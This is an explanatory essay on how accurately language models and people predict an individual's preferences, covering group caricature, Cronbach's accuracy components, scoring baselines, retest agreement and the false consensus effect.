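# How accurately language models predict an individual's preferences, and when they caricature the person's group

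## What would it mean to predict one person's preference without caricature?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers and companies now use such models to predict how a voter would answer a survey question, which product a customer would buy, or which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen. In a demographic simulation, the model is given only attributes such as age, sex, race and party, and answers as a person who has them. A digital twin is a model given detailed records of one real person, such as an interview or hundreds of earlier survey answers, and used to predict that person's answers to new questions. In both cases, the description given to the model is called its persona. Chat assistants do something similar, less formally, whenever they fill in what a user left unsaid.

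A prediction of one person's preference can be wrong. It can also be a caricature, which makes members of a group seem more alike, or the group seem more different from others, than they really are. These two faults are less closely related than one might expect.

Suppose an assistant has to rent a car for a user who has not said what kind he wants. Its records show that he is a 58-year-old Republican man and that his last three rentals were two small petrol cars and a hybrid. The assistant has to predict whether he would like an electric car.

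The assistant could go by what most renters choose, or by his group, if older Republican men lean further one way than other people do. People also use their own preferences as evidence of someone else's, which psychologists call projection. A model's equivalent is its default, the answer it gives when the prompt describes nobody in particular, and that default has a slant. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), a framework for judging simulated people, points to earlier findings that models default to Western, white and masculine perspectives. The assistant could also use individuating information, meaning facts about this man beyond his group membership, such as the hybrid.

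These sources can lead to different predictions. Suppose renters on average rate an electric car at 40 out of 100, people in his group rate it at 30, and he would rate it at 70 if asked. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each such answer into an item mean, which is the average answer of everyone in the sample to that question (here 40), and a deviation, which is how far one person's answer lies from that mean (here +30). Knowing his group moves the guess from 40 to 30, further from his own answer. Only his own record could move it towards 70, and three rentals provide little evidence. A general impression of the man would not help much either, because people deviate in different directions on different questions. In an example from the paper, someone may like jazz more than most people do but like cilantro less.

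Assistants already make such guesses with real money. In *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market run by the AI developer Anthropic, its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Each agent had $100 and whatever its user had told it in an interview of under ten minutes, and it could not check with the user before closing a deal. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The choice seems to have matched his taste, but he didn't need a second one.

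### Variation between groups and within them

How good a guide a group is to one member's answer depends on how much of the variation in answers runs along group lines. The usual measure of variation is the variance: take each answer's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. When a population consists of groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

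The between-group variance measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average, and the within-group variance measures how much members of the same group differ from one another. The between-group share, written η² (eta-squared), is the between-group variance divided by the total variance, or the fraction of variation in answers that group membership explains. It ranges from 0, when a person's expected answer doesn't depend on their group, to 1, when their group completely determines their answer.

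Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B say yes to a question. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the overall average is 0.5. Every answer is 0.5 away from that average, so the total variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are each 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 4% of the total variance, even though a gap of 20 percentage points would look large in an opinion poll. The other 96% is variation among people in the same group.

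Someone who knows only each person's group does best by guessing yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B, which is right 60% of the time. The guesser can't tell the members of A apart, so guessing no for any of them would lower the chance of being right from 60% to 40%. But these guesses describe a population in which everyone in A says yes and everyone in B says no, so group membership explains 100% of the variation in answers.

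Other policies produce other combinations.

| Policy | Guesses that are right | Between-group share in the guesses (real answers: 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes for every A, no for every B | 60% | 100% |
| Yes for everyone | 50% | no variation left to explain |
| Yes for a random 60% of A and a random 40% of B | 52% | 4% |
| Each person's true answer, from full knowledge of the person | 100% | 4% |

Being accurate and avoiding caricature are separate goals, and they conflict when only a person's group is known. Guessing at random in each group's actual proportions represents both groups faithfully but lowers accuracy by eight points. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measures the distortion with a stereotyping index, which is the between-group share of variation in preferences among simulated people minus that share among real people. For the policy that is right most often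 from group alone, the index is 1 minus 0.04, or 0.96, close to its maximum.

Someone can follow that policy without holding any false beliefs about A or B. Psychologists use the term stereotype accuracy for how closely beliefs about a group match the group's measured characteristics, and a guesser who knows that A splits 60 to 40 and B splits 40 to 60 is fully accurate in this sense. The caricature arises when the guesser assigns each group's majority answer to every member. Answering in probabilities avoids that step. Giving each A a 60% chance of saying yes and each B a 40% chance uses the same knowledge, and reading those probabilities as a forecast of how answers will spread recovers the true share of 4%. So part of what looks like stereotyping in a model's output can come from the form of the question, since asking for one answer per person forces the model to choose yes or no.

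### Members too alike, groups too far apart

The between-group share can be too high because the simulated members of each group differ too little from one another, or because the groups are too far apart. This is easier to see with ratings from 0 to 100 than with yes-or-no answers. Suppose two equal-sized groups of real people, A and B, have average ratings of 70 and 50, and the standard deviation within each group (the square root of the variance, roughly a typical distance from the group's average) is 20. Each group's average is 10 points from the overall average of 60, so the between-group variance is 10 squared, or 100. The within-group variance is 400, so the share is 100 out of 500.

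| Population | Average of A | Average of B | Standard deviation inside each group | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| Members too alike | 70 | 50 | 10 | 50% |
| Groups too far apart | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Members too alike and groups too far apart | 80 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Members too alike, difference between groups gone | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0% |

Halving the spread inside the groups raises the share to 50%, and so does doubling the gap between them, although these are different errors. A simulation can also lose half of the real spread inside each group and still show a share of zero if it loses the gap between the groups. The share is a useful summary, but readers also need the gap and the spread. The two errors are harder to separate on yes-or-no questions. If a model predicts that 90% of group A and 10% of group B say yes, when the true figures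 are 60% and 40%, the variance within each group drops from 0.24 to 0.09 because nearly unanimous groups have little room for disagreement.

Psychologists had already drawn this distinction in studying human judges. In *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, a set of studies of how Black and White American students saw each other's groups, Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) measured perceived stereotypicality and perceived dispersion separately. For stereotypicality, they asked what percentage of a group had attributes that fit its stereotype and what percentage had attributes that contradicted it, then took the difference. For dispersion, they asked where the group's highest and lowest members would fall on each attribute. The two measures may be quite unrelated under some conditions, so a judge can see a group as both highly stereotypical and varied, or as neither. Out-group homogeneity, the tendency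 to see members of another group as less diverse and more stereotypic than they see themselves, can appear on either measure.

Research on language models uses the word "flatten" in two ways. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) use it to mean that differences within a group disappear, such as those between Black women and White women. Chen and colleagues use it to mean that differences between groups disappear, and they report that models exaggerate those differences instead. The two findings are compatible, because a model can make women too similar to each other and too different from men. Wang and colleagues also distinguish flattening from misportrayal, in which a model's answer resembles what outsiders imagine a group would say more than what its members do say. Misportrayal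 can make a group's average wrong without changing its spread or its distance from other groups.

Free text needs a different test because a paragraph has no variance in the ordinary sense. Cheng and colleagues borrow one from writing on drawn caricature, in which the artist exaggerates the features that set the sitter apart. They define a simulated answer as a caricature if readers could tell it apart from an unspecified person's answer and it also exaggerates the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic. In their example, GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, writes about computers and electronics as "a person" and as "a nonbinary person". The first text is about electronics, while the second is mostly about identity. Both conditions are necessary because groups do differ on some questions. In the 60/40 example, a model that gave identical answers for A and B would not appear to stereotype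 them, but it would still be wrong about them.

### One person or a whole population

The random policy in the 60/40 example matches both groups exactly but is hardly better than a coin toss at predicting any given member's preference. Ahn and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment. Shuffling a model's predictions for one question, so that each person receives someone else's, leaves the average and spread unchanged. Predictions that matched the population still match it, but they are no longer linked to the people they were made for. Ahn and colleagues therefore grade predictions at three levels: whether the average prediction for a question matches the item mean, whether the predictions spread out as real answers do, and whether each person's predicted deviation matches their actual deviation.

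Predicting an individual's preferences requires matching that person's own answers, not just the average and spread that a population simulation needs. Most research has not tested for this match. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only the averages, 11 checked the spread, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces how the field moved from simulating populations to modelling individuals. It notes that Argyle and colleagues, whose work gave the field the term "silicon samples" for model-generated respondents, matched the overall distribution of answers but did not assess whether individuals matched.

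Progress on one goal can set back the other. *Mind the Gaps* notes that matching the distribution better can reduce accuracy on single responses, which is consistent with the arithmetic above (60% falls to 52%). *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a case in each direction. On a question about immigration, giving a model more of each person's profile improved its predictions of individuals, but the model also chose "quite good", already too frequent among its answers, even more often, and the simulated population became less like the real one. On a question about media use, more profile information brought the simulated population closer to the real one but lowered individual accuracy.

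### Who needs which

Pollsters need synthetic answers to represent a population. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from AAPOR, the professional association of American survey researchers, says synthetic answers should reflect the true distribution of attitudes, the correlations among them, and the variety within and across subgroups. The correlations make this standard harder to meet, because shuffling the answers to each question separately would keep every question's distribution correct but remove the tendency of people who favour one policy to favour another. Swapping whole answer sheets between people would preserve those correlations, and pollsters can accept that because nobody reads a poll to learn what one respondent thinks. Many pollsters, though, would not accept synthetic answers in place of real ones at all. "We only interview real people," says Courtney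 Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

Market researchers mostly want to know how groups differ, so for them caricature is the worse fault. Chen and colleagues describe the typical decision as picking the segment with the strongest demand and estimating how far its demand exceeds that of the others. A firm given the predictions that were right 60% of the time will conclude that everyone in A wants the product and no one in B does. If it then sells only to A, it loses two in five of all its willing buyers.

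A personal assistant serves one user, so it needs to predict that person's preferences. Its guesses could be wrong for the man who wanted the electric car even if they would look right in aggregate across a million users.

Surrogates who decide for patients face the most demanding version of this problem. The standard of substituted judgment requires them to choose as the patient would have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) compares two proposed aids. Rid and Wendler's Patient Preference Predictor would infer a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar demographics. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would fail to respect the patient, because it would not rest on the patient's own values. Neither better accuracy nor a lower between-group share would answer that objection.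 Earp and colleagues propose instead to train a language model further on material written by or about the patient.

It is disputed whether personal data would let a model predict a patient's own preference rather than the group's. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's record contains relevant evidence, the surrogate can read it directly, and that if it contains none, the model will at best fall back on population-level correlations and make them sound personal. The second point applies well beyond hospitals, because a fluent answer in a person's own style may still rest entirely on the person's group. The first is less secure, because a long record can hold indirect evidence that no relative would think to connect with a ventilator or a feeding tube. Only comparing the model's predictions with the patient's own stated choices could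 establish how much that evidence adds.

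## How can a prediction score well while knowing nothing about the person?

Most ways of scoring predictions against a person's own answers give a good deal of credit for knowing what people are like in general. For example, a stranger can correctly predict that a particular customer would rather have a working phone than a broken one. Psychologists met this problem in the 1950s, when they were trying to find out whether some people understand others better than most.

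In a typical experiment, a judge filled in a questionnaire as they thought another person would, and researchers measured the judge's empathy by how closely the answers matched that person's own. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, the psychologist Lee Cronbach (1954) showed algebraically that such a score mixes four abilities, two of which require no knowledge of the particular person. The analysis is best known from the journal article that followed in 1955.

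### Cronbach's four components

Suppose Ana and Ben rate three holidays from 0 to 100, and a judge who has met them both predicts their ratings.

| | Beach | Museum | Boat trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Ben's ratings | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Item mean | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Judge's predictions for Ana | 75 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Judge's predictions for Ben | 65 | 55 | 45 | 55 |

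The judge's predictions average 60 and the real ratings average 50, an error in overall level that Cronbach called elevation. Differential elevation is about who gives higher ratings in general. Ana's ratings average 20 points more than Ben's, but the judge expected a gap of 10. Stereotype accuracy is about which holidays people in general prefer, and here the judge underestimated how far the beach stands out. Differential accuracy covers what remains after these, each person's particular likes and dislikes. Ana rates the museum 40 points higher than Ben does, twice the gap that her generally higher ratings would explain, but the judge predicted the same 10-point gap for every holiday.

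The sum of the six ratings' squared errors splits exactly into these four parts. The last column of the next table gives the errors of a rival prediction that uses the item means, 70, 40 and 40, for both people.

| Component | What the judge has to know | Judge's squared error | Rival's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | How high ratings run overall | 600 | 0 |
| Differential elevation | Who gives higher ratings overall | 150 | 600 |
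| Stereotype accuracy | Which holidays people rate higher | 400 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | Who likes which holiday unusually well | 400 | 400 |
| Total | | 1,550 | 1,000 |

The rival scores better without distinguishing Ana from Ben, even though the judge correctly identified Ana as the more enthusiastic.

Cronbach's "stereotype accuracy" is the ability to predict how the average person in the sample answers each question. It doesn't refer to beliefs about ethnic groups or genders. A judge could score high on it while holding false beliefs about how women differ from men, and the reverse is possible too.

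Cronbach used the analysis to question published findings. In one study, group leaders had seemed better than other members at estimating what percentage of their group would agree with various statements. The leaders may have had more insight into the group, or they may have used the right part of the percentage scale more often. Cronbach also tried the method on eight candidates for interviewing jobs who had interviewed one another at Cornell University. Their predictions of which questions would get higher answers correlated with the actual answers at about 0.71 on average, but their predictions of who would answer a given question higher generally had low correlations. Cronbach acknowledged that eight people were too few to generalise from.

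### What common scores reward

Studies of language models rarely report these components. Five simpler scores are common, and a predictor that ignores the person can get very different results depending on which one is used. In a small example that shows this, four people rate how much they enjoy four activities on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Seeing friends | Trying new food | Ironing | Filing taxes |
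|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tom | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Lena | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction for everyone | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last row shows a predictor that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. The next table compares it with a second predictor, whose guesses are always exactly one point below these four people's real answers. Several of the scores use correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it isn't affected by whether one set is higher or more spread out than the other.

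| Score | Formula | Same prediction for everyone | Always one point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | predictions equal to the answer ÷ all predictions | 75% | 0% |
| Range-scaled accuracy | 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale) | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Correlation across questions | correlation of predictions and answers over one person's questions, averaged over people | 0.97 | 1 |
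| Correlation across people | correlation of predictions and answers over everyone who answered one question | none, counted as 0 | 1 |
| Squared correlation after removing the item mean | squared correlation of (prediction − item mean) with (answer − item mean), over all people and questions | 0 | 1 |

A predictor can do well on exact agreement, range-scaled accuracy and correlation across questions without any information about the person. It can do well on exact agreement by giving the most common answer to each question. Range-scaled accuracy uses the average distance between prediction and answer, so predictions near typical answers can score well. The correlation across questions can be high if the predictor captures which things people generally rate higher than others, such as seeing friends over paying taxes. This is what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy.

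A predictor that gives everyone the same answer can't do well on the other two scores. Its predictions don't vary across people, so their correlation with people's answers is undefined, and researchers usually record it as zero. Subtracting the item mean from both the predictions and the answers leaves only the deviations to predict. But as the last column shows, a predictor can get a perfect 1 on the correlational scores without getting a single answer right.

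Two groups can therefore report very different correlations for similar systems. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers in 19 new studies with those of their digital twins, and computed correlations across people for each question. They note that an earlier study of interview-based simulations reported a much higher correlation, but computed it across questions for each participant. Even within a single study, correlation can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. When Peng and colleagues replaced demographic personas with full ones, the correlation across people for one outcome, a rating of how far people felt they lacked control, rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but range-scaled accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

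### What ignorance would have scored

Whether 0.75 is a good score depends on how well a predictor that knows nothing about the person would do on the same questions. Even random guessing, the weakest comparison, had a range-scaled accuracy of 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' studies, where the guesses were drawn at random from each scale. Always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75 if real answers were spread evenly over the scale.

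A modal-answer baseline predicts the most common answer for everyone, so it uses no information about the individual. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports results for this baseline and for random guessing on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Random guessing matched 35% of participants' answers exactly, and the most common answer matched 59.3%. A model that scored 55% would do far better than chance but worse than the modal-answer baseline.

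For numerical answers, the usual baseline is the item mean, although the best single guess depends on the scoring rule. Suppose five people answer 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6. Guessing 1, the most common answer, gets the most exact matches. Guessing 2, the median, gives the smallest average absolute error, and guessing 3, the mean, gives the smallest average squared error. If a researcher scores models by absolute error but uses the mean as the baseline, the baseline may be slightly too easy to beat. The baseline also needs to exclude the target's own answer, so Ahn and colleagues average only over other participants.

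A demographic baseline is harder to beat because it uses real answers from people with the same demographics, often through a regression. It is the fairest comparison for a demographic simulation, since both use the same facts about the person. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, uses both the answer frequencies of other respondents and a regression on the same profile as references.

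All of these baselines except random guessing require real answers to the question the model has to predict, and a model facing a new question has none. It could therefore score worse than the item mean only because it misjudged the average. One remedy is to take the baseline from an outside source. For example, the most common answers in the public 2022 General Social Survey matched 56.3% of the answers from Park and colleagues' participants on the 132 questions available for that comparison. Another remedy is to run the same model without the personal details. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, did this with a personality questionnaire that models answered on behalf of Facebook users. Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently make their answers more accurate. Predictions were better for users near the middle of each trait than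 for users at the extremes, where models often stayed close to central values. An average over all users would have hidden this, because many people are near the middle and a central guess is nearly right for them.

### Retest agreement as a yardstick

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unfair to expect a model to match all of them. Researchers therefore ask participants the same questions again, usually some weeks later, and use how often the two sets of answers agree as a benchmark. In Park and colleagues' study, participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks.

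Many studies then divide the model's score by retest agreement, and this can flatter the model. The demographic simulation in the same study matched 60.4% of answers, which is 76% of retest agreement. That sounds like three-quarters of the way to knowing someone as well as they know themselves. But the modal-answer baseline gets 75% by the same division. A more informative calculation starts from the baseline:

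share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

This gives (60.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3), or about 5%. The problem can even reverse the conclusion about a model. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues re-examined, the item mean outperformed the model, reaching 92.6% of retest accuracy compared with the model's 89.0%.

Retest agreement isn't a true upper limit on accuracy either. If someone's mood leads her to answer yes to a question 80% of the time and no otherwise, two of her answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A friend who knows her well and always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, which is 118% of retest agreement. The friend's prediction scores higher than her own second answer because it doesn't vary with her mood. A model that matches retest agreement may therefore still be able to predict the person more accurately.

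### The best guess and a realistic spread

The earlier 60/40 example generalises. If a proportion p of a group says yes, and p is more than half, guessing yes for every member is more accurate than guessing yes at the group's real rate. The difference is p − (p² + (1 − p)²), or (1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks at 12.5 percentage points when the split is 75 to 25. Guessing yes for everyone also removes all variety from the predicted answers.

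*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) uses a similar argument to explain why simulated respondents are so alike. A model that lacks information about a person's beliefs is most often right when it gives the most common opinion, so rewarding accuracy could produce uniform answers even from a model that has learned how varied opinions are. This remains a hypothesis. Language models first learn by assigning probabilities to the next word, under a scoring rule that rewards probabilities that match how often each word actually follows. Any pressure towards the most common answer therefore more plausibly comes from later training or from asking for one answer per person.

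Stated probabilities avoid this conflict, and researchers can grade them with the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. These are the expected results for members of a group in which 60% say yes.

| Answer for each member | Exact agreement | Brier score | Variety in the answers |
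|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 0.40 | None |
| Yes or no, drawn at the real rate | 52% | 0.48 | Correct |
| "60% yes" | 60% if read as yes | 0.24 | Correct if read as a distribution |

No other stated probability has a lower expected score than the true 60%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *Probable but Not Valid* scores models' probabilities this way as forecasts of each respondent's own answers, and Park and colleagues did so for 200 participants. The probabilities still have to be right. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares asking a model for a group's distribution of answers with asking it to simulate individual members. Asking for the distribution came closer to the human averages and spread, but it produced too much disagreement where real people nearly all agreed. Simulating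 individuals did better in those cases.

With numerical answers, the best guess has a precise amount of spread. Let σ be the standard deviation of real answers around the item mean, s the standard deviation of the predictions, and r their correlation across people. If the predictions have the right average, then:

average squared error = σ² − 2rsσ + s²

The average squared error is smallest when s, the standard deviation of the predictions, equals rσ, where r is their correlation with the real values and σ is the standard deviation of those values. A predictor with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore spread its predictions half as widely as people really differ, and one with no valid information should predict the average for everyone. Cronbach reached this result in 1954 and concluded that someone with inadequate cues should treat people "as if they were very nearly alike". He applied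 it to a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. If the teacher's estimates correlate 0.4 with the real scores, the best spread is 6.4 points, which gives an average squared error of 215. Estimates that varied as much as the real scores would have an error of 307, which is worse than the 256 from assuming every pupil was average.

That advice suits a teacher but not someone simulating a class. The same problem arises in imputation, the practice of filling gaps in a dataset. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, removed half the values from simulated data in which the available predictors explained only a modest part of the variation, then filled them in by two methods. Using the best guess for each value reduced the standard deviation of the completed data from 1.04 to 0.82, and only 5.4% of cases passed a threshold that 10%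 should have passed. The predictors also appeared to explain 41% of the variation instead of 26%, the same kind of error as an inflated between-group share. Adding random noise to each guess corrected all three figures but doubled the average squared error on the missing values, from 0.40 to 0.80. Van Buuren therefore warns, in a textbook section titled *Imputation is not prediction*, against choosing an imputation method by how closely it recreates the missing values.

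*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that one of its 31 models answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts at a question about disliking change. That model nearly matched the human average (1.99 against 2.07) with almost no variation between people. Variation in a model's answers can also come from a poor cue, as well as from random noise. On the same question, the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Flash varied slightly more than people's did, but they correlated −0.94 with a single field in the persona and only −0.10 with the respondents' real answers.

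Predictions can therefore vary too little to match a population and still vary too much to predict individuals well. The table illustrates this with a correlation of 0.2 across people between predictions and actual answers, and a spread 0.63 times the human one. These are rounded averages from the digital-twin studies, taken over slightly different sets of questions, so they don't describe any single question. The table assumes that the predictions have the right average, and sets the error from predicting the item mean for everyone at 1.

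| Predictions | Spread compared with people's | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Correlation 0.2, best spread for individuals | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Correlation 0.2, spread as in the illustration | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Correlation 0.2, full human spread | 1.00 | 1.60 |

These predictions have only about 40% of the variance of people's real answers, yet they exaggerate the differences between individuals. The best correction is to multiply each predicted deviation from the item mean by about 0.32, which is the correlation between predicted and real answers (0.2) divided by the ratio of the predicted to the real standard deviation (0.63). When the model predicts that two people will differ by 30 points, their real answers differ by about 10 on average. The predictions contain some real information about each person but have more error than predicting the item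 mean for everyone. Widening them to match the human spread would increase the error further.

A large experiment on European survey data gives similar results to this illustration. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from the attributes of real respondents in 28 countries and had two models answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The models' answers correlated with those of the matched individuals at 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The reported variances imply that the models' answers had roughly 94% and 80% of the human spread, respectively. Dividing each correlation by the corresponding spread gives about 0.3, so the models again exaggerated differences between people roughly threefold. Much of this exaggeration was tied to the persona's attributes, which accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance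 in the models' answers as in those of the real respondents.

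## How well do people predict what someone else wants?

People predict each other's preferences whenever they choose a present, cook for guests or speak for a sick parent, so their accuracy is a useful standard for judging models. Often the easiest evidence for them to use is their own taste. Using oneself as a guide to others is called projection, and psychologists have studied it since at least 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating also expected more of it from others. Projection is often a sensible strategy, and many people would predict better if they did more of it, although researchers long treated it as a mistake.

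### The false consensus effect

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The sign read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse and still get their course credit. After choosing in private, they estimated what percentage of others would agree to wear the sign. Another 104 students answered the same questions about an imagined request.

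| Request | Agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused | Gap between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's", imagined | 53% | 64.6% | 31.2% | 33.4 points |
| "Repent", imagined | 51% | 58.3% | 29.7% | 28.6 points |
| "Eat at Joe's", real | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% | 17.5 points |
| "Repent", real | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% | 40.2 points |

In every case, people who agreed expected more agreement than people who refused. The same pattern appeared on 32 of 34 items in a questionnaire about habits, tastes and expectations. Students who preferred brown bread to white thought 52.5% of college students did too, while those who preferred white bread thought 37.4% preferred brown. Some tastes showed almost no effect. People who preferred the city and people who preferred the country differed by less than two percentage points in their estimates of how many students preferred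 the city.

*False Consensus Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, defines the effect as overestimating how many others share one's choice, which is also what the name suggests. The standard test is less demanding, because it compares the estimates of people who made different choices with each other and not with the true number. Students who agreed to wear the real "Eat at Joe's" sign underestimated how many others would. When two groups give different average estimates of the same number, at least one average must be wrong, but everyone may still have reasoned well.

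Ross and colleagues also found that people read more into choices they would not have made themselves. Students in the real experiment rated the personalities of two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed to wear the sign and one who had refused. The researchers added up how far each set of ratings lay from average across eight traits. Among students who had refused, the total was 139.7 for the person who agreed and 106.8 for the person who refused. Among students who had agreed, the totals were 120.1 and 125.3, so they saw the two choices as about equally revealing. A choice can therefore seem to reveal a lot about someone mainly because the observer would have chosen differently.

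### One's own choice as evidence

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the students in the sandwich-board study may have been reasoning correctly. If a choice is common in a population, any one member is more likely to make it. Dawes (1999) points out that this relationship works in both directions, so a single person's choice, including one's own, is evidence of how common that choice is.

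Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the sign, and every percentage from 0 to 100 seems equally likely to her. Her best estimate is 50%. She then realises that she would wear it herself, which is more likely if most students would wear it than if few would. By Bayes's rule, her estimate should rise to two-thirds. A student who starts from the same position and refuses should lower his estimate to one-third. Two rational students would therefore differ by 33 points. Averaged over the two signs, the observed gaps were 31 points for the imagined request and 29 for the real one.

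The justified gap shrinks as people learn more about the population. If two people's earlier knowledge is worth n observations and they make opposite choices, their estimates should differ by 1/(n + 1). Complete ignorance, in the sense used above, counts as n = 2. At n = 9, the gap falls to 10 points. Stanford students presumably knew something about other Stanford students, so a 30-point gap was probably too large, but the experiment did not measure what they knew.

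Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people would predict others' attitudes more accurately if they projected their own views more. Each participant predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student or their own spouse. Although participants already projected heavily, 65% could have predicted more accurately by giving their own views even more weight. However, 63% projected too much when predicting consumers, compared with 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Hoch's explanation for why more projection would often have helped is that people had trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently, so their own views could be a better cue than the alternatives, even if an imperfect one.

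Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tried to separate justified projection from excessive projection. They asked participants to estimate what percentage of people agreed with each of many statements, subtracted the true percentage from each estimate, and correlated each participant's errors with that participant's own answers. If someone projects by the right amount, their errors should be about the same on average for statements they agree with and statements they reject, so the correlation should be near zero. A positive correlation means they project too much.

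Their example uses four actors. 70% of film-goers like actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D. A film-goer who likes A, B and C might guess that 80% of film-goers like each of them and that 20% like D. The correlation between her errors (guess minus actual percentage) and her own tastes is then 0.66, so she has projected her tastes too much. If she instead guesses 60% for A, B and C and 40% for D, the correlation is −0.17, so she has projected slightly too little.

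The researchers gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and asked what percentage of people would agree with each. The average correlation was 0.16, so the students projected their own answers onto others too much. The paper's averages imply that the statements a student agreed with were roughly 6 percentage points more popular than the ones the student rejected, but students estimated a gap of about 14 points. Warning them about the bias did not reduce it, and neither did showing them the true percentage after every estimate.

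Even so, projection gave the students nearly all of the little accuracy they had. Their estimates correlated only 0.07 with the true percentages, and this fell to 0.01 once Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. The finding is compatible with Hoch's, because the students were predicting the general adult population, which is much like the average consumer. Most of Hoch's participants also projected too much when predicting the average consumer.

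People also give their own answer more weight than an equally informative answer from someone else. In a second experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 97 students how many people would agree that criticism or scolding hurts them terribly, then showed them what they believed was a randomly chosen student's answer. In the final estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of 21 points, and the other student's answer under 10.

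The psychologist Daniel Ames found in three studies that people projected more and relied less on stereotypes when they saw a group as similar to themselves, and did the reverse when they saw it as different. This is reasonable if they judge the similarity correctly, but if they misjudge it, they will use their own tastes where they don't apply or ignore them where they would have helped.

### Partners and relatives

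Knowing someone well should be better evidence than projection or stereotypes. Spouses predict each other better than they predict strangers, but by less than they think. In Hoch's study, predictions correlated at 0.51 with a spouse's actual attitudes and at 0.08 with the average consumer's. When Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986) asked spouses to predict each other's preferences for new product concepts, the correlation was only 0.27.

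The figures are higher for everyday activities. Swann and Gill (1997) asked couples and college roommates to predict how much the other person liked things such as going to a bar or cleaning a room, and reported correlations of 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for roommates. These correlations are across activities, so much of each can come from knowing that most people would rather go to a bar than clean a room.

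*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) offers a more direct comparison. It reports 25 experiments on how people read one another. In one, people predicted how their romantic partner, or a stranger they had just met, would answer 21 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. The questions covered topics such as old-fashioned tastes and whether the person would like to spend a year in London or Paris. The results below are for people who could use any strategy they liked.

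| | Predicting a partner | Predicting a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in scale points | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| Correlation across questions | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Exactly right, out of 21 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Number they thought were exactly right | 13.4 | 8.3 |

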